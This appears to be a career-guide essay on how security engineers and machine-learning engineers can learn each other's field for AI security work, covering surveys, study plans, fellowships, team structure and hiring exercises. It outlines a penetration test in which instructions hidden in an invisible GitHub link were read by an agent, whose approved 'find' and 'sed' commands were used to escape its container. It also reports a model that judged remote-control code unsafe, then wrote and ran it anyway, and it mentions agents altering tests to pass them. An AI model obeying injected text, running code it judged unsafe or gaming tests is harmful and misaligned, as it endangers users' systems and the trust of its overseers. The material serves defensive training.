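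Newer studies are smaller or look at narrower groups. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* and found that a security background was associated with concern about attacks on models, while a machine-learning background was not. The evidence for this difference is too weak to rely on. The p-values (the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed) were 0.017 and 0.035 for the two measures of security background, and 0.101 and 0.056 for machine learning. None of the four is below about 0.008, the threshold under a common correction for running six such tests. Ten of the 12 had worked with machine learning, leaving only two for comparison.

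Security staff may know more about AI than they did in 2020. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. The researchers prepared five risks of language models to discuss and deliberately left out prompt injection and data poisoning, but participants kept bringing these up. The researchers only accepted people who had used language models, so other security staff may know less.

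What people build is a better test of what they know than an interview. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at IBM Research attacked two commercial agent products in 2025. One was an assistant that suggests fixes when a developer adds a special tag to a bug report on GitHub, a code-sharing site. An outsider could hide instructions in an empty link in the report. The link was invisible on the web page, but the model read it.

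The assistant could run only approved commands, which its developers had chosen from those that agents often used in benchmark tests. Two of these, "find" and "sed", can start other programs through little-known options. The developers had banned one such option of "find" but not another that does nearly the same thing. The testers used these gaps to take control of the container, which was not properly isolated, and from there they could reach copies of other repositories.

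When the testers asked about earlier precautions, the developers said that anyone who tagged a report was consenting to whatever the agent then did. They had also assumed that the company's cloud system was secure enough because it already hosted ordinary applications. The case shows which security knowledge the developers lacked, but it does not prove that machine-learning engineers make these mistakes more often, because Eykholt and colleagues don't give the developers' backgrounds.

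### An application-security engineer learns machine learning

An application-security engineer has spent six years at a bank, where she reviews code and deals with flaws that outsiders report. She wants to join a team such as the AI Security Institute's Misuse Red Team. She can already write a threat model, read unfamiliar code quickly and look for another way around a check that blocks her. But she has never trained a machine-learning model or designed an experiment, and she has no publications.

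80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) recommends an order of study for software engineers. They begin with the basics, for example through an online course, and then spend 200 hours or more rebuilding and debugging well-known algorithms. At this stage they should also contact the team they hope to join, which can tell them what to skip.

Daniel Ziegler was a strong programmer with only basic knowledge of machine learning when he and a housemate studied it full time for about six weeks in 2018. They read 20 to 30 papers, spending about two hours on each including discussion, and took two to ten days to rebuild each algorithm they chose. If he worked 40 hours a week, reading and discussing the papers took about a fifth of his time. He then became a machine-learning engineer on OpenAI's safety team. This is only one success story, and the head of that team had advised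 him on what to study.

Ziegler practised on programs that learn to play simple games. For a job that involves language models today, the engineer might adapt the plan like this:

1. Train a small text classifier and test it on examples she has held back.
2. Build a small transformer and train it on ordinary text. Many mistakes in machine-learning code produce a slightly worse model instead of an error message, and she needs practice in finding them.
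3. Fine-tune an open language model and measure what improved and what got worse.
4. Attack the result, adjust the attack when it fails, and report how often it works.

A security engineer could show that she has learned machine learning by publishing a classifier that detects requests for scam letters, with code that others can run. Her test set should include honest requests and whole attack techniques that were absent from training. She should also train the classifier several times, which security work rarely teaches people to do, because training usually starts from random weights and the results vary. If five runs of the old version catch 88, 91, 92, 94 and 95 per cent of attacks, a new version that catches 95 per cent in a single run may be no better.

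Such a project would not replace the research record that the Misuse Red Team looks for. She might do better to aim first for a fellowship that leads to a paper, or to take a conventional security job at an AI company and work with its researchers.

### A machine-learning engineer learns security

A machine-learning engineer who has spent four years training the model that recommends products in an online shop is interested in jobs like OpenAI's Agent Security role. He writes good Python, runs large jobs in the cloud and knows how to measure an error rate. He would also expect an agent rewarded for passing tests to try changing the tests. But other people have always set up his accounts and networks, and he has never tried to break into a computer system.

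He should probably start with how an operating system keeps programs apart, including file permissions and system calls (the requests a program makes to the kernel). Then he could build a simple container, cut off its network access and see what stops working. Cloud permissions come next, and a useful exercise is to find the smallest set that still lets an agent do its job. He should also practise attacks early, first in capture-the-flag exercises and then against his own container, because he will not know which restrictions matter until he has bypassed a few.

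A good demonstration would be to rebuild a small version of the GitHub assistant on a private machine, reproduce its flaw and repair it. He has to show that the agent can do no serious damage even if an attacker controls every command it runs, and banning more options of "find" would not show that. The agent should run on a disposable machine with no outbound connections, no useful credentials and a copy of only one repository. Then he should ask an experienced attacker to try to break into it and publish what they find.

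One project does not give someone the deep expertise in isolation techniques that OpenAI wants. The AI Security Institute's cloud security role looks like a more realistic first step because it leaves room for learning on the job.

The bank's engineer can practise on public models and data, and she can see from her test results whether she is improving. The shop's engineer has a harder time judging his progress. If he finds no way out of his sandbox, it may be secure, or he may not be good enough yet to break out. This is perhaps the best argument that security is harder to learn alone.

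### Fellowships, courses and certificates

Anthropic's programme for AI security fellows pays people to do four months of full-time research with a mentor. For the groups starting in May and July 2026, applicants had to be fluent in Python and have the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada. Anthropic also looked for a strong technical background, which could be in cybersecurity, mathematics or physics. Experience of hacking or machine-learning research helped but was not required. Anthropic selected fellows using references, technical assessments, interviews and a discussion of research. Fellows receive $3,850 a week in the US or £2,310 in the UK, and about $15,000 a month for computing.

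Anthropic reports that over 80 per cent of fellows in earlier groups produced papers and over 40 per cent received full-time offers. These figures seem to cover its wider fellows programme, not only security, and Anthropic does not say how many people took part. Fellows who got through such a selection might also have found good jobs without the programme, so the figures are weak evidence of how much it taught them.

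80,000 Hours recommends three other fellowships, MATS, Astra and SPAR, to people early in their careers, but gives no entry requirements or results for them.

University courses have a mixed record. Three of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had learned about attacks on machine learning in university courses. Each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. Two said their courses were mostly reading papers. Practical exercises may work better. Kakkad and colleagues built two capture-the-flag challenges in which students poison a model's training data, and report that the format engaged students at Carnegie Mellon University. Their interest doesn't show whether they could protect a real model afterwards.

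Certificates in AI security are new. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the professional association ISACA offers separate certificates in AI security management, audit and risk, and ISC2, another association, announced in July 2026 that it had begun developing its own. Kam Karaji, who directs cybersecurity for the NFL, does not yet require any of them, the magazine reports. He prefers to find out in conversation whether a candidate can think critically about where AI works and where it fails. For the posts described here, a working project would probably help an applicant more than a certificate.

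Many people learn without any programme. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) surveyed 29 cybersecurity practitioners and found that 93 per cent had taught themselves and 55 per cent had some formal education in the subject. Many had done both.

A company that wants to retrain its staff has to give them time. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine cites a SANS and GIAC report in which nearly 60 per cent of organisations called lack of time their main barrier to training. The 200 hours in the 2018 guide would take almost a year at four hours a week, or about three months at two full days a week.

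### Teams of specialists

Many companies will find it easier to hire one expert in each field than to find or train somebody who knows both. But each expert may then examine only half of the system.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. None of the conventional teams had attacked an AI component. The AI teams all had, but none reported scanning the surrounding software or exploiting its flaws. The paper proposes treating AI red-teaming as a branch of conventional red-teaming and putting both kinds of expert on one team, since an attacker will use whichever part of the system is weakest.

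Their opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and that cybersecurity procedures could impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. That worry may be fair for research on how training produces bad behaviour, but it is less convincing for a finished product, where the model and the software fail together. Published papers may also exaggerate the split, because companies do not publish most of their tests.

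Specialists in each field need enough of the other's vocabulary to settle disagreements. Suppose a security engineer gets past a filter and reports that it is broken, and a machine learning colleague replies that it works 99 per cent of the time. Both are right, but they can decide what to do only if each understands what the other means. The security engineer should know what tokens, fine-tuning and held-out data are, and her colleague should be able to explain trust boundaries, least privilege and what an attacker could access with a stolen credential.

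A manager can look for several signs that a team is badly mixed:

- Nobody can say who is responsible for defending the model.
- The security review covers the servers and accounts but treats the model as somebody else's product.
- The model team reports accuracy on ordinary requests and has never asked anyone to attack the system.
- The agent's permissions come from whatever helped it score well in tests.
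- Unusual alarms go to people who cannot interpret them, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

Short work tests can reveal the same gaps in candidates. Each of these would take about an hour:

| Exercise | What a good candidate does | Gap that a poor answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Review an agent that may run 20 approved commands, including "find" and "sed" | Asks what each command can start, then limits what the whole machine can reach | Isolation |
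| Explain how an agent with no internet access reached a website through a package server | Traces every service the agent can contact and the permissions of each | Networks and trust boundaries |
| Judge a classifier that blocks 99.5 per cent of test attacks, most of them reworded training examples | Notices the overlap and asks for new techniques and honest requests | Evaluation of models |
| Decide what to do about an attack that worked once in 40 attempts | Runs it more often and considers how bad a single success would be | Statistics |
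| Explain a flaw to a colleague from the other field | Checks which terms the colleague knows and agrees on a next step | Communication |

The observed success rate in the fourth exercise is 2.5 per cent, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1 to about 13 per cent. A candidate who calls the report either a fluke or an emergency is going beyond the evidence.

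The manager should try the exercises on current staff before using them to reject anyone. If the team's best engineers do badly on an exercise, it is probably flawed. Nobody should have to pass all five. A company can require a specialist to pass the exercises in their own field and use the others to find out which skills their colleagues will have to supply.

### As AI systems do more of the work

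A candidate could use an AI system to write most of the scam classifier or the sandbox described above, so employers will learn more by asking why she made her choices than by looking at the finished code. Capture-the-flag results are also losing some of their value, since Anthropic says its model Claude can outperform human teams in some cybersecurity competitions.

AI systems are also taking over work that companies used to pay engineers to do. 80,000 Hours reports that the Firefox team fixed more security bugs in its first month with Anthropic's Mythos than in the whole previous year. In an ISC2 survey described by Infosecurity Magazine, 56 per cent of security professionals said AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff over the past year.

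The people Thurner and colleagues interviewed valued language models for repetitive tasks such as writing reports, but most rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. They complained that the models lacked technical depth and knowledge of the particular organisation. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so some of these complaints are about models that are now well out of date.

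A finding that may last longer is that participants blamed the problems less on the models than on their organisations' lack of readiness and people's tendency to trust the output too much. Security staff usually complain about false alarms, but these participants worried more about attacks that everyone would miss because the model hadn't flagged them. A better model would miss fewer attacks, but staff would also have more reason to stop checking.

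Eykholt and colleagues saw another limit in their second test, on a platform where customers build their own agents. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the machine, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The container did not restrict outgoing connections. Somebody still had to restrict what the model could do, regardless of its security knowledge.

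Writing routine code, sorting alerts and finding familiar kinds of flaws will probably lose value first. Deciding what to protect, setting an agent's permissions and designing tests that could expose errors in its work should hold their value for longer. These tasks depend on which losses a particular company can tolerate, and they limit the damage when an AI system makes a mistake. It is hard to say how much longer, because a model that can break into a network may soon be good at designing one. Even then, a company would be unwise to let an agent set its own permissions.

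AI also makes the second field easier to enter, because it can explain unfamiliar code and help with the programming. This may help the bank's engineer more than the shop's, because she can check a claim about her classifier by running an experiment, while he may not recognise bad advice about isolation until someone breaks in.

The harder problem is how beginners will get practice. Karaji told Infosecurity Magazine that sorting alerts and writing documentation are boring, but that people learn how systems behave and how attackers think by doing them. A company that automates this work could keep some of it for training. Each week, a junior engineer might investigate 20 alerts chosen at random from those the AI system had dismissed, without seeing its reasons. If three of the 1,000 alerts she examined over 50 weeks turned out to be real attacks, and the system had dismissed 100,000 alerts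 in that time, the company could estimate that the system had missed about 300 attacks.
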